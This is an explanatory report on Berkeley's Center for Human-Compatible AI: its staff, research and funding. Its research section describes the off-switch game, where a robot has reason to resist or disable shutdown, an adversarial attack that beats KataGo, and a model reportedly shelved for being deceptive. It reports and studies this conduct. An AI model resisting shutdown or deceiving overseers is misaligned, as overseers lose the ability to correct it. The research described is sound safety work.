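Before joining Amazon, Abbeel worked at OpenAI in 2016 and 2017 and co-founded the robotics company Covariant. When Amazon opened an AI lab in San Francisco, it gave his title as Amazon Scholar, which it uses for academics who work for the company alongside a university post. In a December 2025 memo to employees, Amazon put him in charge of the research team that builds its most advanced general models and said he would continue his robotics work. Those duties would be hard to combine with running a university center day to day.

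Dragan directs AI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind while remaining an associate professor at Berkeley, according to her FAR.AI profile, *Anca Dragan*. In a July 2025 conference talk, *What to optimize for*, she traced her work from a Berkeley lab, through the self-driving car company Waymo, to Google's Gemini model. Her subject has stayed much the same. She has long argued that deciding what a machine should optimize is harder than getting it to optimize well, which is close to CHAI's founding idea.

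Neither Abbeel nor Dragan seems to have given up a Berkeley post. A tenured professor can often take leave for a company and come back later, which a researcher on a one-year contract can't do. But a professor who is mostly at a company takes on fewer students. Of CHAI's 20 listed PhD students, one names Abbeel as adviser and one names Dragan and Russell as co-advisers.

Two younger professors, Pierson and Serina Chang, have joined. Both are assistant professors with ties to Berkeley's program in computational precision health. Pierson studies inequality and healthcare, and Chang uses AI to study human behavior and public health. Pierson's group was recruiting in April 2026, when an advising blog at the University of Washington carried its advertisement (UW ECE, 2026). One of the group's projects generates scientific hypotheses using sparse autoencoders, which break a neural network's internal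 activity into pieces that people can interpret. The advertisement lists safe and reliable machine learning as one possible interest, along with health and the social sciences.

Pierson and Chang make CHAI's faculty younger, and both are building labs at Berkeley. They do not obviously replace Abbeel and Dragan, whose work on robots that learn what people want was central to the original research program.

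### Successful training or lost capacity?

The departures arguably served the aim of CHAI's first funder, Open Philanthropy, which hoped to enlarge a small field. A center that kept its graduates would not have done that. Some alumni now train other researchers, some of whom have come to Berkeley. Biyik did a PhD at Stanford with Sadigh, a CHAI alumna, before spending a year as a postdoc with Russell and Dragan. Julian Yocum worked with Hadfield-Menell at MIT and then started a PhD at Berkeley in 2024. Dragan and Shah both lead safety work at Google DeepMind, which gives people from CHAI more influence over a major company's models than they could have had by writing papers about them.

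A less favorable interpretation is that CHAI keeps losing the people who make it productive. Senior students do much of the mentoring. For example, at least seven former interns worked with Gleave during his PhD, on projects such as making reward functions easier to interpret. When he left to start FAR.AI, CHAI lost a supervisor as well as a student. Only one of the 18 PhD graduates, Rashidinejad, is listed on the page as a current CHAI researcher, and none has joined Berkeley's faculty. The center has to teach new students the same skills every few years, while companies and nonprofits get the experienced researchers.

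For students, the optimistic interpretation seems better. They would have left Berkeley anyway, since very few PhD graduates get a permanent job where they trained. Others have taken over the mentoring. Recent interns have worked with the PhD students Rachel Freedman, Niklas Lauffer and Bhaskar Mishra, and the postdocs Ben Plaut and Khanh Nguyen.

Losing professors is more serious, because admissions don't produce a replacement for Dragan or Abbeel. A professor on leave still holds a post, so EECS can't simply hire somebody else into it, and even a new hire might have no interest in CHAI. Dragan may well do more for AI safety at Google than at Berkeley, but CHAI still has one fewer professor with time for new students.

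### How much rests on Russell

Russell is now the main adviser. Of the 20 listed PhD students, 12 name an adviser, and 11 of those name Russell, six as their only adviser and five jointly with another professor. The remaining one names Abbeel. Russell also advises a master's student and mentors five of the seven research fellows.

Those numbers, like the rest of the page, are probably out of date. Russell is the only adviser listed for six students, but two of them, Freedman and Arnaud Fickinger, started in 2019 and have probably finished by now. That would leave four students who depend on him alone. The eight students who list no adviser could raise that number, although some of them surely work with other professors.

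The shared students are in a safer position, because each of the five has a different second adviser. Two of those advisers, Dragan and Nika Haghtalab, appear on CHAI's people page, and the other three are Berkeley professors with no listed role at the center. Being part of a large department helps CHAI here, because students can find a second supervisor there without the center having to hire one.

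Russell has many commitments besides CHAI. ARI lists him as director of both CHAI and the Kavli Center for Ethics, Science, and the Public, another Berkeley center, which he has led since its creation in 2022. He also helped found the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI. In the year to May 2023 he gave "hundreds of invited talks and media appearances" by CHAI's count. According to his log, he gave a keynote for the Dutch parliament on April 12, 2023, met a US congressman on the 13th, and met the staff of three senators on the 14th.

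Russell's schedule leaves him too little time to supervise a dozen or more researchers closely every week. Postdocs, senior students and second advisers must do much of this supervision, so CHAI depends less on him for its daily research than it appears from the adviser counts. His public work also brings the center attention, and probably donors and applicants. That work would be much harder for others to take over than the supervision.

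### If Russell retires

In October 2026 The Information's *Aligning AI With Human Goals Might Be Impossible* still described Russell as a Berkeley computer science professor. But he earned his first degree in 1982, which puts him in his mid-sixties. American universities cannot legally force tenured professors to retire at a fixed age, so when he retires is largely his choice.

A professor can continue doing research after retiring. An emeritus professor at the University of California remains a member of the faculty senate, and the university can recall retired professors for paid part-time work, normally up to 43% of full time. Russell could probably supervise his existing students until they finish their degrees. But a lab needs new students to keep going, and he would be less able to promise them five or six years.

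If he stopped work suddenly, people with no other advisor or mentor would be affected most. The students he alone advises would need another professor in EECS, and the five fellows would need another mentor.

It is less clear who would run CHAI. The people page names an executive director and an assistant director, but no faculty deputy. Nitzberg could keep running the workshop, the internships and the accounts, but he is not a professor and can't be PhD students' main adviser. CHAI also seems to be outside the university's formal system for research units, so it has not had to hand over its leadership under a ten-year limit.

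Abbeel and Dragan know the center best and have tenure, but each would have to give up or cut back a senior job at a company. Pierson and Chang are building their groups at Berkeley, but they don't yet have tenure and work mostly on other subjects. One of the affiliates might be a better fit. Jacob Steinhardt, an associate professor of statistics and EECS, already works on making AI systems reliable and keeping them under human oversight. Dawn Song, a full professor in EECS, works on deep learning and security.

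Any new director would also have to raise money. Open Philanthropy made the founding grant largely because of Russell's standing in the field, and a successor could not assume that his donors would stay.

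## Research that a computer science department recognizes

Whoever succeeds Russell will have an easier job if computer scientists value CHAI's research for its own sake. PhD students and young professors in computer science advance largely by publishing at selective conferences such as ICML and NeurIPS, two of the biggest in machine learning. Reviewers look for a precisely stated problem, then a theorem, an algorithm or an experiment. A student who can put safety research in that form can earn a degree and a job from people with no special interest in safety. CHAI's best-known papers show that this is possible, though critics worry about what the research loses when it is made to fit that form.

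### A game in which only the person knows the goal

CHAI's founding idea, cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, grew out of two faults in ordinary inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a person's reward from their behavior. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) illustrates both with the example of a person making coffee. First, a robot that learns from someone's mornings that coffee is rewarding might try to get coffee for itself instead of fetching it for the person. Second, the ordinary method assumes that the person acts as efficiently as possible, as if no robot were there, but a person teaches the robot better by slowing down, explaining the steps and showing it where the spare supplies are.

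The paper therefore treats the problem as a game between a human and a robot. Its formal ingredients are:

- a set of world states, S;
- a set of actions for the human and another for the robot;
- a transition rule, T, which gives the probability of each next state from the current state and both players' actions;
- a set of possible reward parameters, Θ, from which the human knows the true one, θ, and the robot does not;
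- a reward function, R, which depends on the state, both actions and θ, and pays both players the same amount;
- a starting distribution, P₀, which tells both players how likely each state and each θ is at the outset;
- a discount factor, γ, between 0 and 1, which makes later rewards count for less.

The human and the robot share a reward, which gives the human a reason to teach and the robot a reason to learn, without anyone programming either behavior directly.

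In one example from the paper, a human makes two items, each a paperclip or a staple, and then a robot makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth θ and a staple is worth 1 − θ, and at the start θ is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. Suppose θ is 0.49, so the human very slightly prefers staples. Two staples are worth 1.02 and one of each is worth 1.00, so a human who ignored the robot would make two staples. The robot would then conclude that θ was below 0.5, act on the average of 0.25, and make 90 staples, worth 45.9. If the human instead gives up 0.02 by making one of each, the robot makes 50 of each, worth 50, which is 4.1 more than the 90 staples.

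Hadfield-Menell and his co-authors also proved that such a game can be converted into a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), a standard problem in which a single decision-maker cannot see everything that matters. Computer scientists already had algorithms for POMDPs. In a simulated navigation task, the robot learned more from demonstrations designed to teach than from expert ones. The researchers concede, however, that the conversion assumes somebody can program both players to follow a joint plan, which is "clearly infeasible in reality" when one of them is a person.

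A definition like this suits a PhD program because it leaves problems for later students to solve. In *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018) reduced the complexity of solving these games by an exponential factor and relaxed the assumption that the human is rational. Conventional funders supported the work too. The 2016 paper's acknowledgments list DARPA and a Berkeley center for research on self-driving, along with CHAI and the Future of Life Institute, and its lead author had an NSF fellowship.

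### The off-switch game

The same four Berkeley researchers then asked whether a robot would let a person turn it off. Almost any goal gives a machine some reason to resist, since it can't achieve the goal once it is off. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models a robot that can act at once without asking the person, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for the person to decide whether to allow it.

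Suppose the action is worth +10 to the person with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. The person knows which value is correct, but the robot knows only the probabilities. Acting at once has an expected value of 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2, and switching off is worth 0. If the robot waits, the person allows the action when it is good and switches the robot off when it is bad, so the expected value is 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6. Waiting is therefore worth 4 more than acting at once, even though the action is probably good.

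But people make mistakes. If the person chooses wrongly with probability e, a good action goes ahead with probability 1 − e and a bad one with probability e. Waiting is then worth 0.6 × 10 × (1 − e) − 0.4 × 10 × e, or 6 − 10e.

| Person's error rate | Value of waiting | Advantage over acting at once |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 6 | 4 |
| 10% | 5 | 3 |
| 20% | 4 | 2 |
| 40% | 2 | 0 |
| 50% | 1 | −1 |

A more confident robot has less reason to wait. If the action is good with probability 0.9, acting is worth 8 and waiting for a perfect judge is worth 9, so the advantage of waiting disappears if the judge is wrong 10% of the time. With these payoffs, the robot should wait only if the person is less likely than the robot to be wrong. Hadfield-Menell and his colleagues describe a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone. The car is more likely than the toddler to be right about what it should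 do, so it would be irresponsible to give the toddler an off switch.

The paper models a human who errs mostly when little is at stake, which is less crude than assuming a fixed error rate. If the robot's belief about the action's value follows a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², the advantage of waiting equals σ² times a measure of how strongly the person's choice responds to the true value, minus |μ| times the chance that the person overrules the robot's best guess. More uncertainty therefore strengthens the incentive to wait, if the person is more likely to allow better actions.

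A robot that is less sure than its evidence warrants will be less useful. Its uncertainty also tends to disappear as it learns. Once the robot is certain what the person wants, it gains nothing by waiting for the person's decision, and any chance of human error makes waiting worse than acting. The paper also lists as a limitation that its robot can learn only from the person's decision. A robot with other sources of information might disable the switch, learn what it needs elsewhere, and then decide for itself.

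Other researchers quickly took up the problem. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) called the original paper's assumptions about belief and error typically unrealistic. It worked out the robot's best choice for any belief and any pattern of human error, and showed that this choice depends on just five statistics. The paper came out of a workshop in MIRI's network and was partly supported by a research council grant, so the game interested people both inside and outside the small AI safety community. Work on the game continued until at least 2024, when *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* appeared.

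### Beating superhuman Go programs

In CHAI's most widely noticed experiment, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) attacked KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program. They chose it because they expected it to be unusually hard to exploit. KataGo is far better than any human, and playing against itself should have taught it to resist such attacks. The experiment needed no new theory of human goals, and ICML published the paper, *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, in 2023.

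KataGo learned by playing itself. The attacking program instead played against a fixed copy of KataGo and learned only from its own moves. When it searched ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. It could run that network on any position but had no access to the network's weights. The researchers started the attacker against weak versions of KataGo and moved to stronger ones as it improved.

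The first successful attack got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead on points. It won 99.9% of games when KataGo did not search ahead. The team then added a rule that completely stopped this attack and trained a new attacker, which got KataGo to build a large ring of stones and then captured the ring. KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture.

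The ring attack won all 1,048 games against the patched KataGo when KataGo played without search. It won 97.3% of 1,000 games against the unpatched version searching 4,096 positions per move, a setting that makes KataGo much stronger than the best human players. It still won 72% of 50 games when KataGo searched 10 million positions per move, which takes over an hour on good home hardware. Training the attacker took 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo.

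The attacker loses to human amateurs, but people can learn its strategy. Kellin Pelrine, the team's Go expert, studied its games and then, without a computer's help, won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server.

KataGo's developers responded in December 2022 by starting 0.08% of its practice games from positions where the ring trick was under way. By May 2023 the original attacker had lost all 50 of its test games against a newer network that searched only 32 positions per move. After more training, the attacker won 47% of games against the same network when it searched 4,096 positions per move.

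Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three more thorough defenses:

- **Practice on known attack positions.** This stopped the original attacker completely, but a retrained version won 92% of games. A different trick, in which KataGo gives away two stones for no reason, won 91% against the strongest network from the end of 2023. Against a May 2024 network searching 65,536 positions per move, another ring attack won 56%.
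- **Nine rounds of attack and defense.** The final program beat nearly all the earlier attackers. New versions of the ring attack still won 90% and 81% of games, the second after training with less than 5% of the defender's computing power.
- **A different kind of neural network.** The team built a professional-level Go program on a vision transformer, a design from image recognition, in case KataGo's original design was to blame. Ring attacks beat it too.

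These defenses worked against known attacks and made some new ones harder to train, but a determined attacker could still win. This is worrying for AI safety because Go has fixed rules, a limited set of moves and programs that play far better than people, while designers of a general assistant have none of these advantages.

CHAI can claim only part of the credit. Tony Wang, who was at MIT, and Adam Gleave, then at Berkeley and FAR.AI, contributed equally. Michael Dennis, a Berkeley student, found the odd board position that inspired the project, and Russell and another Berkeley professor, Sergey Levine, gave guidance and feedback. The later paper on defenses lists no Berkeley affiliations. Gleave had graduated and taken the research to FAR.AI, which shows how easily a lab can lose a successful project when a student leaves.

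### The publication record

Russell's count of 32 student papers in the twelve months to April 2023 is hard to check because the publication lists in the same progress report include only about 18 with a CHAI student as an author. The lists may be incomplete.

Russell's own list has 12 distinct items, not counting a second entry for the Go paper. Five are ICML papers, and three are from other conferences on AI, statistics and robotics. The rest are two journal papers, a preprint about software, and a *Nature* article arguing for a ban on AI weapons. A computer science hiring committee would recognize most of that list without knowing anything about CHAI.

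Government recognition came more slowly. In October 2022, eight years after Russell raised the possibility of an NSF research program, CHAI held its first government-funded workshop, an NSF-backed weekend meeting of 51 people on provably safe AI. The workshop was welcome, but it was much less than a research program. Good papers seem to have helped CHAI's students get jobs more than they helped the center replace its donors.

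CHAI does not appear to have published a later annual count. Its news page lists individual papers, several of them from workshops at big conferences. Workshop papers usually count for less in academic hiring than main conference papers, but the page is too selective to show a decline.

### What CHAI works on now

Recent papers still develop the 2016 idea, under the broader name "assistance games". *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025), which also appeared at ICML, describes an assistant that helps a person build a house in a world like the video game Minecraft but cannot see the person's plan. There are more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible plans, compared with fewer than 20 possible goals in earlier work.

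A standard learning algorithm failed at this. Most of the assistant's early guesses were wrong and lost it points, so it learned to build almost nothing. AssistanceZero separates prediction from action. A neural network predicts the person's next moves and the likely rewards, and a search procedure uses those predictions to choose what to do. In simulations, a model of a human builder working alone took 200 building actions on average and completed 71% of the house. With the assistant, the model took 158 and the pair completed 80%. The assistant also saved real people a significant number of actions, and its helpfulness ratings came close to those of an expert human helper. When it built a wall too high and the person broke one of the extra blocks, it removed the rest.

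Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) studied assistance games theoretically in *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*. In each of T rounds, a person has a preference and acts on it, and an assistant that sees only the action responds. The benchmark is the total reward from the best fixed pair of strategies, chosen with hindsight. The new algorithms guarantee about 63% of that total (exactly 1 − 1/e), minus a shortfall that grows roughly as T to the power 3/4. The shortfall per round therefore halves when the number of rounds rises about sixteenfold, or fourfold if the person and assistant agree on a code beforehand.

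The method has the person change strategy only rarely, so the assistant has time to catch up. The paper also proves that no efficient algorithm can guarantee a larger fraction than 63%, unless a widely held belief about the limits of computation is wrong. But the guarantee holds only if the person follows an algorithm too. This leaves much the same gap between theory and practice as the one acknowledged in the 2016 paper.

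CHAI's research extends beyond assistance games. Two of its postdocs, Khanh Nguyen and Benjamin Plaut, worked with Tu Trinh and Mohamad Danesh on when a system should act alone and when it should ask an expert. They found that asking for help when uncertain mostly reduces the harm from a system that has learned the wrong goal, although their methods had "substantial weaknesses". Rachel Freedman, a PhD student, supervised a project on making language models less likely to flatter their users.

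### Publishable problems and frontier models

Researchers who need academic approval may choose problems they can finish and publish, whether or not those are the problems that make AI dangerous. FHI's researchers felt a similar pressure in their early years. The pressure is especially awkward for CHAI, which set out to change the field's direction and may find that hard while it needs the field's approval.

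The history of assistance games partly supports this objection. Nine years after the idea appeared, Laidlaw and colleagues wrote that researchers had used it only for "very toy problems". The dominant way to train AI assistants is still human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and training favors the kind they like. Laidlaw and colleagues proposed a way to use assistance games for language models instead, but they tested their method on a house-building task, not on language models.

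An assistance game needs a true reward function for the machine to learn. *The Specification Trap* (2025) argues that no such function exists if the philosopher Isaiah Berlin was right that some values have no common measure. It also points out that a machine can change its surroundings until what it learned about people no longer applies. The paper still calls Russell's approach the strongest of its kind, because a machine that is uncertain about values will accept correction.

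CHAI's researchers have addressed part of this criticism. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues let the person's preferences change from round to round, but they fix the whole sequence before the game starts, so the assistant cannot influence it. CHAI researchers studied such influence in a 2022 ICML paper on recommender systems that shift what their users want. Neither approach settles whether a single reward function can represent a person's values.

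The evidence for drift is weaker. The 2016 paper ended with a call for machines that "provably converge to the right purpose as they go along". A decade later, Russell co-wrote a paper about much the same game, with "provably optimal" in its title. If academic rewards have distorted CHAI's agenda, they seem to have kept it abstract rather than led it away from its founding question.

Computing power and access to models are harder problems for a university. Laidlaw and colleagues kept their Minecraft world small so that academic labs could train on it. Stanford HAI, the university's AI institute, has campaigned for a national resource that would give academics "costly compute", according to its *Annual Report 2024* (2025). Money would not solve the whole problem, because companies do not have to let outsiders study unreleased models. The Go attack was possible because anyone can download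 KataGo and run it millions of times.

The Go attack is also the best reply to this objection. It took about three weeks' work for a hundred graphics processors (2,223 processor-days), which a university and a nonprofit could manage together. A small team found a serious flaw that professionals and enthusiasts had missed in years of use. Researchers can also get computing power from outside groups such as the Center for AI Safety, which reported that its cluster supported 77 safety papers in 2024. Proving theorems takes very little computing power, so a lab like CHAI can still contribute where the companies' advantage is smallest.

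Publishing in mainstream venues is also part of CHAI's strategy. In *Our Research*, the center calls collaborations with other AI groups "key to integrating our perspectives into mainstream AI research." On that view, an ICML paper is useful partly because it reaches people who would never attend a safety workshop.

Russell replies that the companies are working on the wrong problem. In the fall of 2026 OpenAI scrapped a model it had planned to release as GPT-6.1 Astra, after tests showed that the model was deceptive and otherwise misaligned. "I think it's about time," Russell told The Information. A Ukrainian account of the interview, InternetUA's *Повністю узгодити ШІ з людськими інтересами неможливо* (2026), gives more of his argument. Russell regrets having introduced the term "alignment" in 2014, because it led people to think the solution was a machine that knows exactly what humans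 want, a goal he considers unattainable. Under what he calls the standard model of AI, a person specifies an objective and the machine pursues it. This worked in laboratories, where machines could do little. It becomes dangerous in the wider world, as in the story of King Midas, who wished for everything he touched to turn to gold and lost his food and his family when it did.

Since the 2016 papers, CHAI's alternative has been a machine that stays uncertain about human goals and keeps learning about them from people. If Russell is right, more computing power would not fix the standard model, and a university lab is a reasonable place to develop a replacement. But the off-switch game shows that the replacement would be difficult to build, because the machine has to remain uncertain enough to accept correction while learning enough to be useful. Nobody at CHAI has yet shown how to do that in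 a frontier language model.

Companies also have little commercial reason to adopt a new approach while the existing one sells. Russell wants governments to require certification before a model goes on the market, as they do for passenger aircraft. Such a rule could give companies a reason to use methods that come with proofs, if CHAI or anyone else can make those methods work at the necessary scale.

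## Renewed grants and an outside nonprofit

Open Philanthropy supplied about four-fifths of CHAI's publicly known income between 2016 and 2026. Its last large grant to the center was due to run out around January 2026, and no announcement of a replacement has turned up. CHAI still advertised a job, offered internships and invited about 250 people to its workshop that year, so it still had some source of money.

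Some donors support CHAI by giving money to BERI, the outside nonprofit that employs Russell's assistant, so the money never passes through Berkeley's accounts. BERI hires people and buys things for the center, which lets CHAI avoid a good deal of university procedure. BERI also helped FHI, but FHI still closed.

### The 2021 renewal

The founding grant of $5,555,550 covered the five years to 2021. In 2019 Open Philanthropy added $200,000 over two years for research by graduate students and postdocs. The January 2021 renewal now totals $11,955,246 over five years. Open Philanthropy expected the larger sum and long commitment to let CHAI expand its research and student training.

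The renewal averages $2.39 million a year, more than twice the founding grant's $1.11 million. It exceeds the $1.5 million to $2 million Russell had wanted for the center's first year, but is about a third of the $7 million a year he thought a fully funded center could spend.

Open Philanthropy revised the amount in April 2024 without explaining why. EA Forum's *Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence*, a reference entry on an effective altruism website, puts the funder's support for CHAI at just over $17.1 million as of June 2022. The three grants now total $17.7 million, so the revision probably increased the amount by up to $600,000, or about three months of funding at the renewal's average rate.

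In April 2022 CHAI had around 30 graduate students and postdocs and a staff of five (Russell, 2022, *CHAI Progress Report*). Split evenly among those 35 people, the renewal would have provided about $68,000 each per year, with nothing left for travel, computing or events. Some of them were probably supported partly by teaching, fellowships or their advisers' grants.

### Other private donors

CHAI's second-largest known source of funding is the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), which evaluates applications and advises wealthy donors on which grants to make. The main donor is Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype. SFF lists $779,000 from Tallinn for CHAI in the second half of 2020. CHAI (2020) announced the gift as $799,000, so one figure is probably a typing error. In 2021 Tallinn gave another $898,000 for the work of Andrew Critch, CHAI's part-time research scientist. Both gifts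 went to the UC Berkeley Foundation, which receives donations for the university.

The same donors gave about $1.5 million for CHAI through BERI between 2020 and 2023, including $250,000 from the technology entrepreneur Jed McCaleb. The fund lists no award under CHAI's name after the first half of 2023.

Effective Altruism Funds, which pools smaller donations, had given CHAI over $120,000 by June 2022. Individuals also donated, but CHAI has not published a total. In 2022, Russell also won a senior fellowship from AI2050, a philanthropic program. According to Schmidt Sciences' *Community Perspective*, he is using it to work with two Berkeley colleagues, Sanjit Seshia and Alvin Cheung, on AI systems that reason with explicit knowledge. The fellowship supports Russell's research and does not depend on his running a center.

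Several later grants also supported named people around CHAI. In 2024 Tallinn gave $365,000 for Emma Pierson's work at Berkeley. In February 2025 Open Philanthropy recommended $775,000 for Anca Dragan's InterACT Laboratory, according to Longterm Wiki's *UC Berkeley — InterACT Lab*, and also supported the lab's work through BERI. Both professors belong to CHAI, but each has a separate lab and can raise money without the center. Together with the money for Critch, these awards come to about $2 million.

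This helps the research last more than it helps the center last. Pierson and Dragan could keep their students if CHAI closed. But when a donor pays Dragan's lab directly, that money does not go to CHAI's workshop, interns or executive director.

### One small federal award

The federal government has contributed very little. NSF gave $93,856 for the October 2022 workshop on provably safe AI, about as much as Open Philanthropy's renewal provided every two weeks. The NSF award ran from September 2022 to February 2023.

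The workshop's participants were to propose a research agenda, and NSF would use their report, along with one from a related workshop on ethical design, to decide whether to start a grant program. According to CHAI's *NSF Convergence Accelerator Workshop*, the program could have been worth up to $40 million over three years. But CHAI would have had to compete for a share, and no large federal award to the center is publicly known.

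The 2025 cuts to federal research funding affected no known CHAI grant, since the workshop award had ended two years earlier. They could still have hurt the center indirectly, because one of its students has a defense fellowship, Pierson has an NSF early-career award, and students who share an adviser with another lab may depend on that lab's federal grants. A department short of federal money would also have less to spare for students whose other funding ran out. No reports of such damage to CHAI have surfaced.

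### What has paid for CHAI since January 2026

The answer isn't public, but unspent money is a plausible explanation. Russell described CHAI's income as gifts in both 2022 and 2023. If Berkeley booked the renewal as a gift, the five years were a spending plan, not a legal deadline. The center also seems to cost less to run now. It probably has far fewer PhD students than in 2022, and its people page lists three staff members instead of five.

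Modest savings could keep CHAI running for longer. If it had spent $2 million a year during the renewal, it would have had nearly $2 million left at the end, almost enough for another year at that rate. CHAI has not published its accounts, so this is only an illustration.

Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, may also have extended its support without announcing it. It made a small addition to an existing grant in the 2024 revision, so it is willing to extend support that way. A new five-year grant would be harder to overlook, but funders don't always publish awards promptly.

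CHAI could also find new donors. In 2026 Tallinn gave UC Berkeley $297,000 for a project called HealthcareAI and $15,000 for a workshop on AI and public feedback. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's list does not link either grant to CHAI, and together they would cover less than two months of spending at the renewal's rate.

The center's recent hiring is consistent with shorter-term funding. The research posts that Berkeley advertised for CHAI in September 2025 and January 2026 were both for one year. This is weak evidence, because universities often hire researchers a year at a time, but a center with another five years of secure funding could have offered longer posts.

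### How much depends on one funder

The table adds up CHAI's publicly known income since 2016. It includes the ten-year Leverhulme grant, although Russell had already committed some of that money when CHAI opened.

| Source | Paid to Berkeley | Paid to BERI for CHAI |
|---|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy | $17.71 million | $2.99 million |
| Tallinn and McCaleb, through SFF | $1.68 million | $1.54 million |
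| Leverhulme Trust | $1.50 million | none known |
| Effective Altruism Funds | $0.12 million | none known |
| NSF | $0.09 million | none known |
| Total | $21.10 million | $4.53 million |

Open Philanthropy's share is 81%, or 86% without the Leverhulme grant. The true share is probably somewhat lower, because the table leaves out gifts from individuals, Russell's AI2050 fellowship and the fellowships some students bring with them. It also leaves out what Berkeley pays, including the professors' salaries.

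Together, the other donors in the table gave about $4.9 million over ten years, or less than $500,000 a year, which is around a fifth of the renewal's annual average. If Coefficient Giving stopped supporting CHAI and no new donor appeared, the center would have to shrink substantially.

The parts with the shortest commitments would go first. CHAI chooses interns each year and could choose none. It could cancel the workshop or charge people to attend. One-year research posts would end within months, and the seven research fellows would leave over the next two or three years as their terms expired. The computers would still work, but someone would have to pay the person who maintains them.

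As in any professor-led lab, PhD students would be better protected because they could teach or move onto another adviser's grants. Russell would keep his post, and the theoretical research, which costs little, could continue.

The remaining lab would look like an ordinary professor's group, with perhaps half a dozen students and no staff of its own. CHAI would keep its name but no longer do much of what Open Philanthropy paid for, which was bringing new people into the field.

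Relying on one large donor lets Russell promise students several years of support, which a series of small annual gifts would not allow, and spend less time writing applications. Open Philanthropy seems to have accepted CHAI's dependence more readily than FHI's. Daniel Dewey, an Open Philanthropy employee who had wanted FHI to keep a variety of funders, handled the 2019 grant that added to CHAI's founding money. By then, CHAI already got most of its known income from Open Philanthropy.

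The two main private sources have also become less separate. In 2026 Dustin Moskovitz, whose foundation funded Open Philanthropy's grants, gave alongside Tallinn through the Survival and Flourishing Fund. If Moskovitz lost interest in academic AI safety, both sources might have less money to give.

### How BERI spends money for a university lab

Critch founded BERI in 2017, and Sawyer Bernath has run it since 2020, according to the EA Forum's *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative*. BERI is a public charity that gives free services to university groups working on threats to human survival. When Open Philanthropy first funded BERI's work with CHAI, it explained that BERI exists largely because universities find it hard to spend money flexibly on technical and administrative help.

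Suppose a student at CHAI needs a software engineer for six months:

1. A donor gives money to BERI, either for its work with CHAI or for its work in general.
2. The student or a professor asks BERI for an engineer.
3. BERI finds one, signs the contract and pays the salary.
4. The engineer works with the student at CHAI but is never a university employee.

Berkeley does not have to create a position, approve an appointment or process the pay. The donation should also avoid the university's 10.5% fee on research gifts. But BERI has its own costs, and the first CHAI grant helped pay its core staff.

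Purchases work the same way. BERI offers its collaborators equipment, software, food and rides on its Uber account. It had already helped CHAI with web development and events before the 2017 grant, and the funder thought BERI might later hire research illustrators. These small conveniences matter to professors who would otherwise have to file for reimbursement, but the larger grants paid for people and computers.

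| Date | Open Philanthropy's grant to BERI for CHAI | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| July 2017 | $403,890 | Contractors, part-time employees and BERI's own staff |
| January 2019 | $250,000 | Machine learning engineers |
| November 2019 | $705,000 | One year of machine learning researchers and two years of other support |
| February 2022 | $1,126,160 | A computing cluster and a part-time administrator |
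| January 2024 | $500,000 at first | Interns' stipends, software and computing |

Open Philanthropy had concluded from conversations with professors and students that CHAI could make more progress with more engineers. Its two-year grant in November 2019 let the researchers BERI had hired stay another year. Engineers fit awkwardly into a university lab because they are neither students nor postdocs, and a good one can earn far more at a company.

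The computing cluster was the most expensive item, and Open Philanthropy paid BERI about as much for it as CHAI's founding grant provided in an average year. A university can buy computers too, but BERI could use the same grant to buy the machines and hire someone to maintain them.

Open Philanthropy's *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative CHAI Internships* describes an award of $500,000 over two years for interns. A later listing of what appears to be the same grant gives $1,050,000. For 2026, CHAI advertised pay of roughly $14,000 to $18,000 for a Berkeley intern working 12 to 16 weeks. At that rate, the original $250,000 a year would have paid for about 14 to 18 interns, if none of it went on software or computing. The increase may have been for further years of internships, which would help explain how CHAI could offer them in 2026.

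In January 2022 BERI surveyed 58 people from its 14 university collaborations about how much its help mattered, and received 28 anonymous replies. Respondents thought that 35% of the projects BERI had helped would not have happened otherwise, and that another 54% would have happened more slowly or with more work for them. By their estimate, BERI made little difference to the remaining projects, about 11%.

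These figures probably overstate how much BERI helps. It mostly surveyed people it had helped recently, fewer than half replied, and people who get a free service have a reason to praise it. Even so, saving time is a real benefit, because professors and students in Russell's group can do research instead of dealing with purchasing rules.

### BERI's other university groups

CHAI was BERI's main client in BERI's early years, at least judging by Open Philanthropy's grants. By July 2022 Open Philanthropy had given BERI over $3.3 million, about three-quarters of it for CHAI. But BERI was helping other groups by 2020, when it reported over $1 million of support for groups at Berkeley, Oxford and Cambridge. Two years later it put the total at over $4 million and had added groups at Stanford and MIT.

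The Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative (BERI) has also collaborated with MIT's Algorithmic Alignment Group, which CHAI graduate Dylan Hadfield-Menell leads. Longterm Wiki's *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative — Algorithmic Alignment Group* records Open Philanthropy's support for that work. BERI also received $40,000 for a language model project led by New York University professor Samuel Bowman, according to Longterm Wiki's *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative — Language Model Alignment Research*. More recently, it has handled money for a University of Chicago laboratory on existential risk.

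FHI, at Oxford, was also a large BERI client. In 2021 Tallinn and McCaleb gave BERI $495,000 for its work with FHI and $498,000 for its work with CHAI. They gave another $270,000 through BERI for the Centre for the Governance of AI, which was then part of FHI. FHI therefore had at least as much of this kind of support that year as CHAI did, but still closed three years later.

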